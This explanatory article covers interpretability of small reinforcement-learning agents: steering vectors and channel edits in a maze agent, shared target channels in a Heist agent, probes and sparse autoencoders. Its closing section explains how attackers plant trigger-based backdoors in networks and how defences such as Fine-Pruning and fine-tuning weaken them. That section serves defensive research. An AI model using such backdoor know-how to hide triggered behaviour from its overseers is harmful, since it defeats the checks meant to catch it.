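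The subtraction also works in other agents. Before looking at the 14 others that Langosco and colleagues had trained, Turner gave an 80% probability that it would clearly work in at least seven. It worked in every agent that ever went out of its way for cheese, although one did so too rarely for a clear test. In two of his examples, the edit overshot. The agent trained with cheese in the top right 7 by 7 squares moved away from the cheese after the edit, and the agent trained with the 14 by 14 region weakly avoided it. Turner suspects he should have subtracted a smaller multiple of the vector in the second case. An agent that avoids cheese is evidently still reacting to something about it, so these two agents weren't ignoring it.

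### Why subtraction isn't simply deletion

While the mouse is on its starting square, subtracting the cheese vector is the same as deleting the cheese. On other squares it may not be, because the cheese's effect can depend on where the mouse is.

Let $A(c, s)$ be the activations with cheese in the maze and the mouse on square $s$, and $A(\varnothing, s)$ the activations in the same situation without cheese. The cheese makes a difference of $\Delta(s) = A(c, s) - A(\varnothing, s)$, and the cheese vector is $\Delta(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting square. After the subtraction, the later layers receive

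$$A(c, s) - \Delta(s_0) = A(\varnothing, s) + \big[\Delta(s) - \Delta(s_0)\big] .$$

The term in brackets is the error compared with real deletion.

The network's layout limits this error. At this depth, a pixel in the middle of the image affects about 10 by 10 of the 16 by 16 positions in each channel, so each activation depends on a limited patch of the image. If the patch doesn't contain the cheese, the error is exactly zero. The error is also zero if the patch contains the cheese but neither the mouse's starting square nor its present square, because the patch is then the same in both situations apart from the cheese. The error can differ from zero only where a patch contains the cheese and at least one of the mouse's two positions.

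In a full-sized maze, the cheese can be far enough from both positions (roughly two-thirds of the screen) that no patch contains it together with either of them. Subtracting the vector then only hides the cheese. In a small maze, the mouse and the cheese are always close enough for some activations to depend on both, so the subtraction could have failed.

Transfer between mazes is better evidence about the network, because the cheese has different surroundings in each maze. The vector from maze 0 also made the agent ignore the cheese in maze 795, where the cheese is in the same place but the walls are different. The researchers report that transfer often works if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. So the change that cheese causes in this layer must be similar whatever surrounds it, at least in the mazes they tried. They judged whether transfer worked by looking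 at maps of arrows, not by measuring it across a large sample.

Mini and colleagues first thought that the vector might represent a general drive to get cheese. Adding it should then have made the agent pursue cheese more strongly, but it had almost no effect. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, then suggested that the vector acts on the detection of cheese at one place. Subtracting it would make the later layers respond as if no cheese were there. Adding it would strengthen the signal that cheese is there, which would change little if the network had already detected it.

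A ceiling effect could also explain part of this result, since the median probability was already 0.81. But there was plenty of room for an increase in the mazes where the agent preferred the corner. Turner also found that adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in maze 0 for a very similar network, the agent trained with cheese in the top right 6 by 6 squares. Nobody has explained why adding the vector works in one network and not in the other.

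### A vector for the corner

The second destination can also be changed. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more attracted to the top right when the highest square it could reach there was closer to the corner of the grid. Turner therefore opened a path to the top-right corner of a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. He called the result the *top-right vector*. When he added it to the activations in the original maze, the agent went all the way up instead of stopping in a dead end below the corner.

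The vector from one maze often works in others, though vectors from small mazes can send the agent to the middle of a large one. Adding half the vector to the activations in maze 0 had a minor effect, and adding the full vector had a strong effect. Adding ten times the vector left most of the policy intact, but adding 20 times the vector made the agent tend to move down or left almost everywhere.

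Turner also added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so each edit had about the same effect as it had alone. He was surprised that the two didn't interfere. This is perhaps less surprising when the cheese and the corner are far apart, because the two vectors then change mostly different positions in the grid.

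Subtracting the top-right vector doesn't keep the agent away from the corner. This is the reverse of the cheese vector, which works only when subtracted, and Turner says he doesn't know why. Each vector may work only when it changes what the network detects. The top-right vector comes from two mazes that differ in a piece of wall. Adding it could make the later layers respond as if there were an open path to the corner, and subtracting it could have no effect because the original maze has no such path to remove. Turner prefers another explanation, that the network tracks how much priority the corner has and the vector raises that priority. Someone could compare the two explanations by testing whether the edited agent behaves as the unedited agent does in a maze where the path is open.

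### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The cheese vector treats the layer as a whole. To find out which channels carried the information, Grietzer looked through those that the vector changed and noticed channel 55. Its activations are positive around the cheese, typically about 0.6, and about −0.2 elsewhere, and when the cheese moves, the positive area moves with it. By eye, the researchers identified 11 such channels among the 128. (The Heist agent in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* had no channels that specialised in this way.)

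Setting channel 55 to zero weakened the attraction to cheese slightly but reliably in dozens of mazes, and the researchers saw no other effect. Of the edits to this network, this one is the most similar to the buzzsaw edit, and it had a much smaller effect than the cheese vector.

Increasing the channel had a more striking effect. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. They had changed one of 32,768 numbers. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes and made each free square the target in turn. If the shortest route to the target takes $t$ steps, and the policy gives probability $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ to the right move at step $i$, the score is

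$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t} .$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the route, so long routes don't get a lower score just for being long.

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers changed only channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to 1.0. This difference compounds over a route. The agent would follow a ten-step route without a detour 1.3% of the time at 0.647 per step, and 2.6% of the time at 0.695. The researchers had tuned the strength of both edits, and even larger values in a single channel didn't match the effect of changing all 11.

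Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. That's plausible, since they picked the channels by eye and could easily have missed a weak or irregular one. But the edit may also have fallen short because it raises only one position per channel, while real cheese changes activations over a wider area and by different amounts. To separate these explanations, a researcher could place cheese on the target square, copy all the activations of the 11 channels from that run, and insert them into the run without cheese. Any remaining shortfall would have to come from the other 117 channels.

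All the methods, including placing real cheese, worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner. This fits the behavioural statistics, in which distance from the corner was the best predictor of whether the agent would ignore the cheese.

These experiments show that the channels can influence the agent's route, but not that they carry only the position of the cheese. The resampling test at the decision square suggested that they mostly carry this position, but the result of a second version was less clear. In 30 mazes, the researchers again replaced the 11 channels with values from another maze, but this time measured the average change in the action probabilities over all free squares. They did the same for 11 channels chosen at random from the rest.

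| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese matters only for the channels that seem to track it. But the first number in the table is about 70% as large as the second, and it should be close to zero if those channels carried nothing else. The researchers admit that this result is weaker than they would have expected if their hypothesis were entirely right. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's actions. In support of this, channel 55 had a larger effect than the randomly chosen channel 52 even when the cheese was in the same place (0.18% against 0.06%).

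They also point out that the average doesn't distinguish many tiny changes from a few important ones. At most squares, the corridor allows only one sensible move, wherever the cheese is. The first version measured only the square where the cheese's position should matter, so it better tests how the channels affect the agent's choice. At that square, the most likely move changed in 40% of mazes when the copied values indicated a different cheese position, compared with 11% when they indicated the same position.

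There are several possible reasons why the most likely move stayed the same in the other 60% of cases. In some mazes, the agent was probably heading for the corner anyway. In others, the new cheese position may have required the same turn as the old one. The remaining channels may also have still carried the true position and outweighed the false one. We can't tell from the percentage alone how common each case was.

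### Redundancy and compensation

Setting one channel to a high value can steer the agent fairly well, but removing that channel barely affects it. This combination is typical of redundant channels. As an invented example, suppose each of the 11 channels has an activation of 0.6 at the cheese's position, and the agent turns towards the cheese whenever the total is above 4. The total is normally 6.6. Removing channel 55 lowers it to 6.0, so the agent still turns. Removing five channels lowers it to 3.6, and the agent walks past. But setting channel 55 to 5.5 is enough to make the agent turn, even if all the others are at zero.

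In this example, someone who ablated the 11 channels one at a time would find nothing and could conclude that none of them mattered, although together they determine the agent's choice. So a weak effect from ablating a single part shows that the network can do without that part, but the part may still contribute as much as any other.

Real channels can overlap in function without being exact copies. Mini and colleagues found that raising an activation in channel 88 had much the same effect as raising one in channel 55, while channel 42 seemed to influence the agent only in certain parts of the maze. Attributions also suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. Removing one channel could therefore change the agent's behavior a great deal in a few places and not at all in others, and an average over many mazes would hide this.

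Nothing in the training objective favours keeping information in one place, so training can also strengthen a second channel that tracks the cheese whenever that channel slightly improves the agent's choices.

The other way a network can withstand an ablation is *compensation*, where later layers respond to the loss by relying more on something else. Suppose two channels $a$ and $c$ are both 3 when there is cheese and 0 otherwise. A unit in a later layer computes $b = \max(0, c - a)$, and the attraction to the cheese is $a + b$. Normally $b$ is 0, so the whole attraction of 3 comes from $a$. If a researcher sets $a$ to zero, $b$ rises to 3 and the attraction stays the same.

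Compensation of this kind requires no learning, because the weights don't change and the backup was already present but inactive. It can only happen in layers after the edited one. The network computes all 128 channels in the edited layer from the previous layer, so setting channel 55 to zero doesn't change the other ten channels that track cheese.

Researchers can separate the two cases by running the ablation twice. In the first run, they let the later layers respond to the ablation. In the second, they hold the later units at their values from before the ablation, so only the removed channel's direct contribution disappears. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the attraction falls by 0 in the first run and by 3 in the second, so the later layers made up for all of the loss. In the example with 11 channels, the total falls by 0.6 in both runs.

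The results for the maze agent are consistent with the channels' effects simply adding up. Changing more channels gave more control over the route, and a large value in one channel partly substituted for normal values in several. This doesn't rule out compensation, because raising a channel wouldn't activate a backup that responds only when the channel is missing. The small effect of setting channel 55 to zero could come from addition, compensation, or both.

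The agent's behaviour can also hide the effect of an edit, whatever the network's layout. The agent chooses a new move at every step and is more strongly attracted to cheese nearby. If it happens to take one step towards the cheese after an edit has weakened the attraction, it becomes more likely to take another. An edit could reduce the attraction considerably and still have only a small effect on how often the agent gets the cheese. This is a good reason to measure probabilities at the decision square instead of counting successes.

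### Did the edit remove a perception or a motive?

An agent may ignore cheese because it fails to register that the cheese is there, or because it registers the cheese but doesn't go for it. In people, we would call the first a matter of belief and the second a matter of desire. Mini and colleagues' term "goal representations" suggests the second, while Grietzer's explanation of the cheese vector suggests the first.

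A reader of the online account by Mini and colleagues asked why they treated channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it could encode where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the agent's information about the cheese's location rather than its motivation, and channel 55 changes as that information would.

One reply from the team was that different channels lead the agent to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. Channels 42 and 88 both track the cheese but seem to start different computations, so on this account each channel is a perceptual gate to its own cheese-seeking process. Another reply was that "motivation" is only shorthand for the part of the network that attracts the agent to a target, and that this target follows the cheese whenever cheese is present. Anything that moves the target then counts as changing the motivation. According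 to the same reply, any motive will look like mere bookkeeping once it is broken down into computations, so finding that a channel just records a position is no objection.

Turner uses a similar definition, counting a network as wanting something if, in some contexts, it influences the policy to steer towards that thing. This definition fits *shard theory*, which guided the project. According to shard theory, trained agents learn several goals, each of which becomes active in situations like those in which it earned reward. Each goal consists of smaller circuits that researchers can influence separately. An agent that goes for cheese mainly near the top right, where cheese used to be, is roughly what the theory predicts.

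The reader accepted that motives must reduce to simpler parts, but thought the difference between changing an agent's beliefs and changing its values still mattered in practice. In an agent that makes complicated plans, a false belief could affect behaviour in many ways that nobody could reliably predict. A change to the agent's values, if it has a part that represents them, might be easier to control. The team agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't be a dependable way to control a more capable agent, and said they mainly wanted to understand how learned motives are built.

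The disagreement is partly about what "motive" means. Under Turner's definition, an edit that hides the cheese from the agent does change a motive, since the agent no longer steers towards the cheese. But there is also a factual question of whether the edited agent would still go for cheese that it detected.

Existing results largely answer this for the cheese vector. The vector from one maze stops working when the cheese is more than about two squares from its original position, so the agent ignores cheese only in that area and hasn't lost its general attraction to it. The later layers still have the tendency to approach cheese, but they don't receive the usual signal from that part of the maze. In mazes where the subtraction is exact, they receive the same numbers as they would in a maze without cheese.

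However, subtracting the cheese vector removes everything that the cheese changes up to that layer. If the layer held both a record of the cheese's position and a signal that the cheese was worth approaching, the subtraction would remove both, so it can't show that the layer contains only perceptual information.

The role of channel 55 is less settled. The unedited agent goes past the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes with a decision square. If channel 55 tracks the cheese equally well in those mazes, detecting the cheese isn't enough to make the agent pursue it, and something else determines whether the cheese's position affects the agent's choice. A simple check would be to compare the channel's activations in mazes where the agent takes the cheese with those in mazes where it doesn't. Equally strong activations would suggest that the channel only records the cheese's position,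 while weaker activations when the agent goes for the corner would mean that the channel already reflects part of the choice.

Another reader suggested subtracting the cheese vector at different layers to find where the agent begins to plan its moves. Subtracting it from the pixels would erase the cheese from the picture. The same should hold for later layers as long as they mostly decode the image, so the method would stop working at the layer where planning begins. Turner mentions in a footnote that the researchers had tried the subtraction at every available layer and chosen the one where the result looked most interesting.

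This test can mislead because the method could stop working even at a layer that has nothing to do with planning. In deeper layers, each activation depends on a larger part of the image, so more activations depend on both the cheese and the mouse. A difference calculated with the mouse on the starting square then becomes wrong as soon as the mouse moves.

The value function offers a cleaner test because the same network computes it. One could edit channel 55, or all 11 channels, and measure how the value estimate changes as the mouse approaches the cheese. If the edit stops the network from detecting the cheese, neither the policy nor the value estimate should respond to it. If the edit only stops the policy from approaching the cheese, the value estimate should still rise as the mouse gets close. This test works only if the unedited network's value estimate depends on the cheese, and in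 Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents the estimate did not noticeably depend on the coin.

Cheese has only one use in Maze, so an agent that can't detect it behaves the same way as one that isn't attracted to it. Giving the cheese a second role in a modified game could help separate the two cases. For example, it could block a corridor in some mazes so that the agent must take another route to a different reward. An agent that had lost only its attraction to cheese would still go around it, while one that could no longer detect it would walk into the blocked corridor.

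## What happens when no part of the network stands for a single object?

Channel 55 in the maze agent follows something visible on the screen, but some influential channels further along, in the network's last convolutional layer, seem to track the direction of the next move.

### Two mazes that differ by one wall

In a capstone project for a training course, one researcher asked why the maze agent sometimes goes for the cheese and sometimes for the top right corner. The project started from two mazes that differ in a single wall position, so that the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. The researcher ran the network on both and compared the activations.

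Comparing a maze with and without cheese picks out whatever in the network responds to cheese. If a wall is moved instead and the cheese stays in place, comparing the two mazes picks out whatever responds to the change of route or to the wall itself.

Channel 121's activations differed a lot between the two mazes, but that difference alone could have meant that the channel detected one particular piece of wall. Rotating both mazes gave eight to compare. The researcher summed the channel's activations over the whole grid, because the high values occurred only around the mouse and showed no other pattern. The sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the route to the cheese goes up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

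The researcher then measured the channel in random mazes of 25 by 25 squares, 1,000 with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere. When the cheese was in the training region, a sum above 30 meant that the route to it almost certainly went up, but this was a much less reliable sign when the cheese was elsewhere.

The agent's moves did not become less reliable in the same way. The researcher selected mazes with the mouse on the decision square and a sum above 30. The agent went up in about 95% of them even when the cheese was outside the training region, and so it usually missed the cheese. Channel 73 does the same job for moves to the right. When its sum was above 30 and the cheese was in the training region, the agent went right in 98% of mazes, and the cheese was always that way. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went right in 98% of mazes, but the cheese was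 that way in only 33% and the corner in the other 65%. (Decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it's in the training region, and the researcher didn't control for this.)

In unfamiliar mazes, these channels still affect the agent's moves as they did in training, but the maze no longer affects the channels in the same way. The layers after channel 121 still make the agent more likely to go up when the channel's value is high, but that value is now often high because of the corner.

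### An edit that improves the agent

If that is right, switching off channel 121 should help the agent in mazes where going up is usually a mistake. To test this, the researcher put the cheese exactly in the bottom right corner of 1,000 mazes and ran each maze twice, once with the original agent and once with channel 121 set to zero. The mazes were only 15 by 15 squares because the agent hardly ever finds cheese in that corner of a full-sized maze.

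| | Edited agent found the cheese | Edited agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent found the cheese | 36.6% | 3.5% |
| Original agent did not | 15.7% | 42.2% |

The original agent found the cheese in about 40% of the mazes and the edited agent in about 52%. The four published figures add up to only 98%, and the missing 2% is unexplained, so the gain of 12 percentage points could be anywhere from 10 to 14, depending on where those mazes belong. Either way, the gain is far too large to be chance, since the edited agent found the cheese in about 157 mazes where the original had failed, and failed in about 35 where the original had found it.

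Some of those 35 mazes probably had a route to the cheese that went up at an important junction. The results in others may be due to chance. If the program drew the agent's moves at random from the policy, as is usual, two runs of the same agent would also differ in some mazes. Running the original agent twice on all 1,000 mazes would show how many.

An agent that gets better after losing part of its network sounds odd, but the improvement depends on the choice of mazes. As an invented example, suppose that the agent goes up at a junction with probability 0.8, and that the edit lowers this to 0.5. Where up is wrong, the chance of a correct turn rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Where up is right, it falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If up is right at a fraction $q$ of the junctions, the average chance of a correct turn is

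$$0.8q + 0.2(1 - q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

before the edit and 0.5 after it. The edit therefore helps when $q$ is below one half and hurts when it is above. With the cheese at the bottom right, the agent rarely needs to go up. With the cheese in the training region it needs to go up a lot, and we should expect the same edit to make the agent worse.

After this edit, the agent goes to the corner less and to the cheese more, which is what someone trying to fix its goal misgeneralisation would want. But the experiment can't show whether the edit weakened the agent's attraction to the corner or its tendency to go up, because with the cheese at the bottom right, either change would make the agent reach the cheese more often.

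Putting the cheese in the top *left* corner would separate the two explanations. The agent would have to go up to reach the cheese, but the top right corner would still be the wrong destination. If the edit weakened the attraction to that corner, the agent should reach the cheese more often there too. If it only weakened the tendency to go up, the agent should reach the cheese less often, and zeroing channel 73 should help instead.

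### Many channels that push in different directions

The researcher listed the ten channels in this layer that differed most in the original comparison. Some seem to have a single direction (71 is another "up" channel, and 17 and 123 are "down"). Others seem to combine two, such as "down or left" for channel 21 and "up or right" for channel 7. The researcher checked only channels 121 and 73 in random mazes, so the other labels are more tentative.

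The researcher hypothesizes that each such channel pushes the agent toward a particular move, sometimes because of the cheese and sometimes because of the corner. The last layers add up these pushes, and the agent goes wherever the total is larger. In what they call a wild guess, the researcher suggests that the agent may have learned early in training to head for the top right as a substitute for finding cheese. Training would then have gradually corrected this, but ended once the agent always succeeded, leaving some of the old tendency in place.

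The channel data fit the first part of this. The further the cheese is from the top right corner, the less often channel 121 indicates the route to it. This distance was also the best predictor of the agent's behaviour in the statistics that Mini and colleagues collected.

Zeroing 16 of the channels that looked most important at once changed the policy a great deal in the original maze, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese rather than the corner. The researcher concludes that the information is spread over many channels. Mini and colleagues similarly describe the goal representations in the layer they edited as redundant and distributed.

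However, the researcher doesn't think the 16-channel test is very good. Zeroing makes sense for channels 121 and 21, which are often close to zero in normal play, but channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55. The mean would have been a fairer replacement for channels like this one.

The "up" and "right" channels may also result partly from how the game builds its mazes. With rows and columns numbered from zero, every square with two even coordinates is open and every square with two odd coordinates is wall. On a square with one of each, the mouse can therefore move only up and down or only left and right. The researcher wonders whether a network trained on less regular mazes would have a clear "go up" channel.

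### One set of channels for three keys and a gem

The maze agent has channels for the position of the cheese and, later in the network, channels for directions. The Heist agent has to deal with a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem. According to the University of Cape Town thesis, these four objects share channels in the later convolutional layers, rather than each having its own.

The evidence comes from a T-shaped maze, with the agent at the bottom and one object at the end of an arm. As the agent walked, the researchers recorded four versions of each frame, differing only in the object. They averaged each channel's activations over the whole grid. The same channels were active in all four versions, but at different levels. Over an episode, each channel's four averages mostly rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a.

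A high correlation isn't surprising by itself, because the four versions of a frame have the same walls and the agent is in the same place. Correlation also ignores constant differences between the curves, and the researchers' claim is about those differences. The steady vertical gaps between the curves are therefore better evidence than the correlations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel is at −3 when the blue key is the agent's next target, −2 for the green key, −1 for the red key and about 0 for the gem. Someone might set the channel to zero to remove the agent's response to the blue key. Zero would mean "no buzzsaw" in a channel that detects only buzzsaws, but here it means that the gem is next. Setting the channel to its mean, −1.5, would put it halfway between the values for the green and red keys. No value removes the response to the blue key and keeps the responses to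 the other targets, so any replacement makes the agent react as if it were after something else.

### Adding the same number everywhere

If levels matter this much, raising or lowering all of them might switch the agent to another object. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each of the four arms and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. The unedited agent went for the blue key in 93% of trials. It has to get the blue key first in ordinary mazes, and it evidently keeps to this order even when no lock blocks the gem.

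The edit adds one constant $k$ to every activation in a layer:

$$A'_c(i,j) = A_c(i,j) + k,$$

for every channel $c$ and every position $(i,j)$. It contains no information about keys, gems or where they are. The table gives some of the strongest effects.

| Layer | Constant added | Object the agent went for |
|---|---|---|
| 4a | none | Blue key, 93% |
| 4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| 4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
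| 2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| 2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |
| 1a | best value tried | Gem, 50% |

The agent could still find its way through the maze, but at the most extreme values it more often collected nothing. The researchers had also tried adding and subtracting difference vectors for single objects, as in the maze agent, and found this far less effective.

These numbers are the best results from a search over many constants, so they may slightly overstate the effect. The researchers admit that it's hard to predict which constant leads to which object. The red key, for example, requires a negative constant in layer 4a and a positive one in layer 2a.

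Their explanation is based on how channel 18 of layer 4a changes during an ordinary episode. At the start, its activations are strongly negative along the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object jump to nearly zero. Over one episode, the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive constant therefore makes an early frame look more like a late one, in which the blue key is already gone and the green key is next.

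This accounts for the green key but not the red one. The red key comes after the green one, so a still larger positive constant should send the agent to red, but in layer 4a red peaked at a negative constant. The researchers are unsure why and suggest some kind of wraparound effect. They think the agent is harder to steer to the red key than to the green one because red was always the last key in training.

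### Zeroing part of the map

In the cross-shaped maze, the researchers next set activations to zero only in the areas for the three arms without the green key. The walls stayed the same, and the agent could still walk anywhere. It went to the green key instead of the blue one. In their tests, this kind of edit redirected the agent to an area they had not edited 100% of the time.

The agent ignored the blue key, which was in a zeroed area. As long as each object stays in its own arm, removing an object looks the same as removing a place, so someone who saw only this result could easily think the edit had removed the key itself from the agent's view of the maze.

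The researchers shuffled the objects among the arms to test whether zeroing the left arm removes something specific to the blue key or removes the arm as a destination. If the effect is specific to the key, zeroing should do little when another object is there. Instead, the agent stayed away from the left arm whichever object was there, as expected if zeroing removes the arm as a destination. The researchers call this effect repulsion.

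To find the channels responsible, they started with all 32 and removed them from the edit one at a time, keeping only those that the effect needed. Editing just the remaining 13 still kept the agent out of the zeroed areas in 100% of trials, wherever the objects were. Leaving out one of these 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%. Removing channels in a different order might have left a somewhat different 13, since channels with overlapping functions can substitute for each other.

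"Repulsion" may be too strong a word. Zeroing a whole area could also hide whatever is there, so the agent would skip that arm only because it seemed empty. A researcher could test this by adding an arm with no object and comparing how often the agent enters that arm and a zeroed one. If the rates are about the same, the edit makes an arm look empty. If the agent enters the zeroed arm less often, something is keeping it away.

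The negative activations may not explain the edit's effect. Networks of this kind have steps that replace negative numbers with zero, so the researchers must have recorded the activations before such a step. If one came directly after the edited layer, the later layers would receive zero for every negative activation with or without the edit, and the effect would have to come from the positive activations that the edit also erased. Zeroing only the negative activations in an area, then only the positive ones, would show which of them the agent depends on.

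### Shuffling as a control for other edits

The shuffling test can be applied to any edit said to remove an object, though what has to be shuffled depends on the edit. Moving the cheese is in effect such a test for the cheese vector, which usually fails once the cheese has moved more than about two squares. It is not known whether the vector would also hide a different object in the same place, because Maze has no other object to put there.

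Tests of channel 121 should vary the direction of the cheese. Placing it only in the bottom right corner was a sensible way to test a prediction about "up", but it can't show how the edit affects the agent's pursuit of cheese in general.

The buzzsaw edit in CoinRun is less ambiguous because it applies to the whole image, so it can't have removed the agent's response to just one area of the screen. But it could have removed the response to something broader than buzzsaws, such as any stationary obstacle on the ground. The agent's continued success with moving enemies doesn't rule this out. To check, a researcher could put a stationary enemy where a buzzsaw would normally be and see whether the edited agent jumps over it.

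### What simple classifiers could read from each layer

The Heist researchers also tried to find where the network holds information about the current target. They used *linear probes*, which are classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. One set predicted which object was the current target, and another predicted which direction the agent should go.

| Layer | Target object | Direction |
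|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Dense 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Dense 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Dense 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The researchers interpret this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers use it to choose a movement. The maze agent roughly fits this pattern, since the channels that track the cheese come before the channels that signal a direction. Two stages would also explain why edits to the convolutional layers can change the target without impairing the agent's navigation.

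The figures for the target fall clearly towards the end of the network. The figures for direction are less consistent. They fall between layers 3a and 4a, and the best dense layer is less than four points above layer 3a. In the last row, the probe on the final dense layer predicted direction no better than chance, which is strange because the agent's moves come out of that layer. Perhaps the probe was a poor fit for it.

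Layer 1a is also odd, because the probe for the whole layer did no better than chance, yet the thesis reports that five single channels were over 90% accurate on blue keys, five on red keys and three on the gem. If these figures count only frames in which that object was the target, they need a false-alarm rate, since a probe that always answered "blue" would get 100% on blue keys. If the figures hold up, the network has separate detectors for some objects in its first layer and merges them later. An edit meant to remove the response to one key might then work better in layer 1a than in the layers the thesis focuses on.

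Even if a target can be read from a layer, it may not be possible to change it there. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports little success in using probes to redirect a transformer-based agent in the game Craftax.

### Could the object channels be hidden in a mixture?

Shared channels could also be a sign of superposition, in which the network has a separate feature for each object but spreads each feature over many channels. To check, the researchers trained five sparse autoencoders on layer 3a and five on layer 4a. Each autoencoder had four times as many features as its layer had channels.

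The researchers tested the autoencoder features in the same way as the original channels. In a maze with the four objects at the ends of different arms, they set one channel or feature to a chosen value at a single position and recorded which object the agent went for. Single features, like the original channels, could send the agent to several different objects depending on the value, whereas a feature for the blue key alone should have drawn it only to the blue key. They conclude that the sharing of channels between objects is a real property of the network and not a mixture that the autoencoder could separate.

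The autoencoders explained close to 100% of the variance in the layers, and when the researchers ran the agent on the reconstructions, it kept 99.6% of its performance for layer 4a and 102% for layer 3a. But the autoencoders could have achieved this accuracy by copying the channels. With 32 channels and 128 features, an autoencoder could use one feature for the positive part of each channel and one for the negative part, and reproduce the layer perfectly with 64 features to spare. These features would behave like the original channels. Only a strong penalty on having many features active at once would prevent such copying, so how much we can conclude depends heavily on the number of features active at a typical position.

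Another weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that most of the successful redirections needed test values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. These redirections show how the later layers respond to an extreme input, which may not be how they pick a target in ordinary play. The researchers put more weight on the results from the zeroed areas, since these channels are often zero anyway.

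### How far the Heist results go

The thesis covers one game and one small network, and most of its results come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. The researchers saved 60 checkpoints over about 800 million time steps. They found the pattern of negative activations at other checkpoints too, but the roles of individual channels drifted, so the list of 13 channels may not apply to the same agent a little earlier or later in training.

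They suggest that networks with one goal may develop dedicated channels, as the maze agent did for cheese, while networks with several goals use the same channels for all of them. That's possible, but the two agents also differ in size and training. The maze agent has three times as many convolutional layers, and a smaller network may have to share channels more. The maze agent also trained on a fixed set of mazes, while the Heist agent needed an unlimited supply of levels to learn the game at all.

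The Heist agent had an unlimited supply of training levels, but the order of the keys never varied. "The blue key" and "the first target" were therefore the same thing throughout training, and nothing rewarded the network for telling them apart. An activation level that rises as the agent moves from one target to the next is enough to play the game. The fixed order matters because the result at first seems to conflict with the diversity hypothesis. If varied training levels produce interpretable features, the agent should have had a good chance of developing one for each key.

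Retraining the same small network on a version of Heist that changes the order of the keys from level to level would test whether the fixed order causes the keys to share channels. If separate channels for the keys then appeared, the fixed order would be the likely cause, and it might become possible to remove the agent's response to a single key. If the keys still shared channels, the network's small size or the number of targets would be a better explanation.

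## Can a response planted by an attacker be removed in the same way?

A response planted on purpose has a known cause, unlike the Heist agent's response to the blue key. A *backdoor* is a harmful response that an attacker adds to a network by tampering with its training. The agent plays normally until a cue, the *trigger*, appears in its observation, and then it acts as the attacker intended. In one common test on Atari games, the trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a corner of the screen.

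Researchers who study defences plant backdoors in their own agents, so they know both the trigger and the response. This makes it possible to state exactly what a perfect edit would do. Let $\pi$ be the backdoored policy, $x$ an ordinary frame, and $x + \delta$ the same frame with the trigger. The edited policy $\pi'$ should satisfy

$$\pi'(\cdot \mid x + \delta) = \pi(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi'(\cdot \mid x) = \pi(\cdot \mid x).$$

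Any departure from the first equation is leftover response, and any from the second is a side effect. A researcher can check both on every frame. This trigger changes only what the agent perceives, not the game itself, so ignoring it does the agent no harm. With buzzsaws, the researchers had to count deaths, because ignoring a buzzsaw is a mistake.

Even the attacker doesn't know which units training will use to detect the trigger. A real defender also doesn't know what the trigger is, so practical defences have to work without that information.

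### Pruning silent units

Of these defences, the one most similar to ablation comes from image classification. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built on the observation that triggers activate units that are inactive on clean inputs, meaning inputs without the trigger. A defender can therefore run the network on clean inputs, record each unit's average activation, and delete the least active units first. They did this to the channels of the last convolutional layer in three networks, which recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs.

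The first channels deleted respond to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so removing them changes nothing. Further deletions weaken the backdoor, and later ones reduce the network's accuracy on clean inputs. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tell when the backdoor is gone. They can only measure accuracy, so they have to keep deleting until it falls.

When Liu and colleagues stopped pruning after losing about 4% in accuracy, the trigger's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for digits, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The success rate dropped sharply only after they had deleted 68 to 82% of the layer's channels. Pruning also depends on the backdoor having its own units. In a digit network where the backdoor shared units with the ordinary task, reducing the trigger's success rate to the same 13% lowered accuracy by 55%.

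Fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean inputs, can miss units that are inactive on those inputs. These units don't affect the output there, so the training gives no signal to change their weights. Fine-tuning alone left the trigger working 44% of the time for digits and 92% for signs. Pruning first and then fine-tuning reduced these rates to 2% and 29%, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

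Some newer methods try to estimate what the trigger does inside the network. If the trigger is known, the exact answer for unit $i$ is

$$\text{TAC}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x + \delta) - f_i(x)\big],$$

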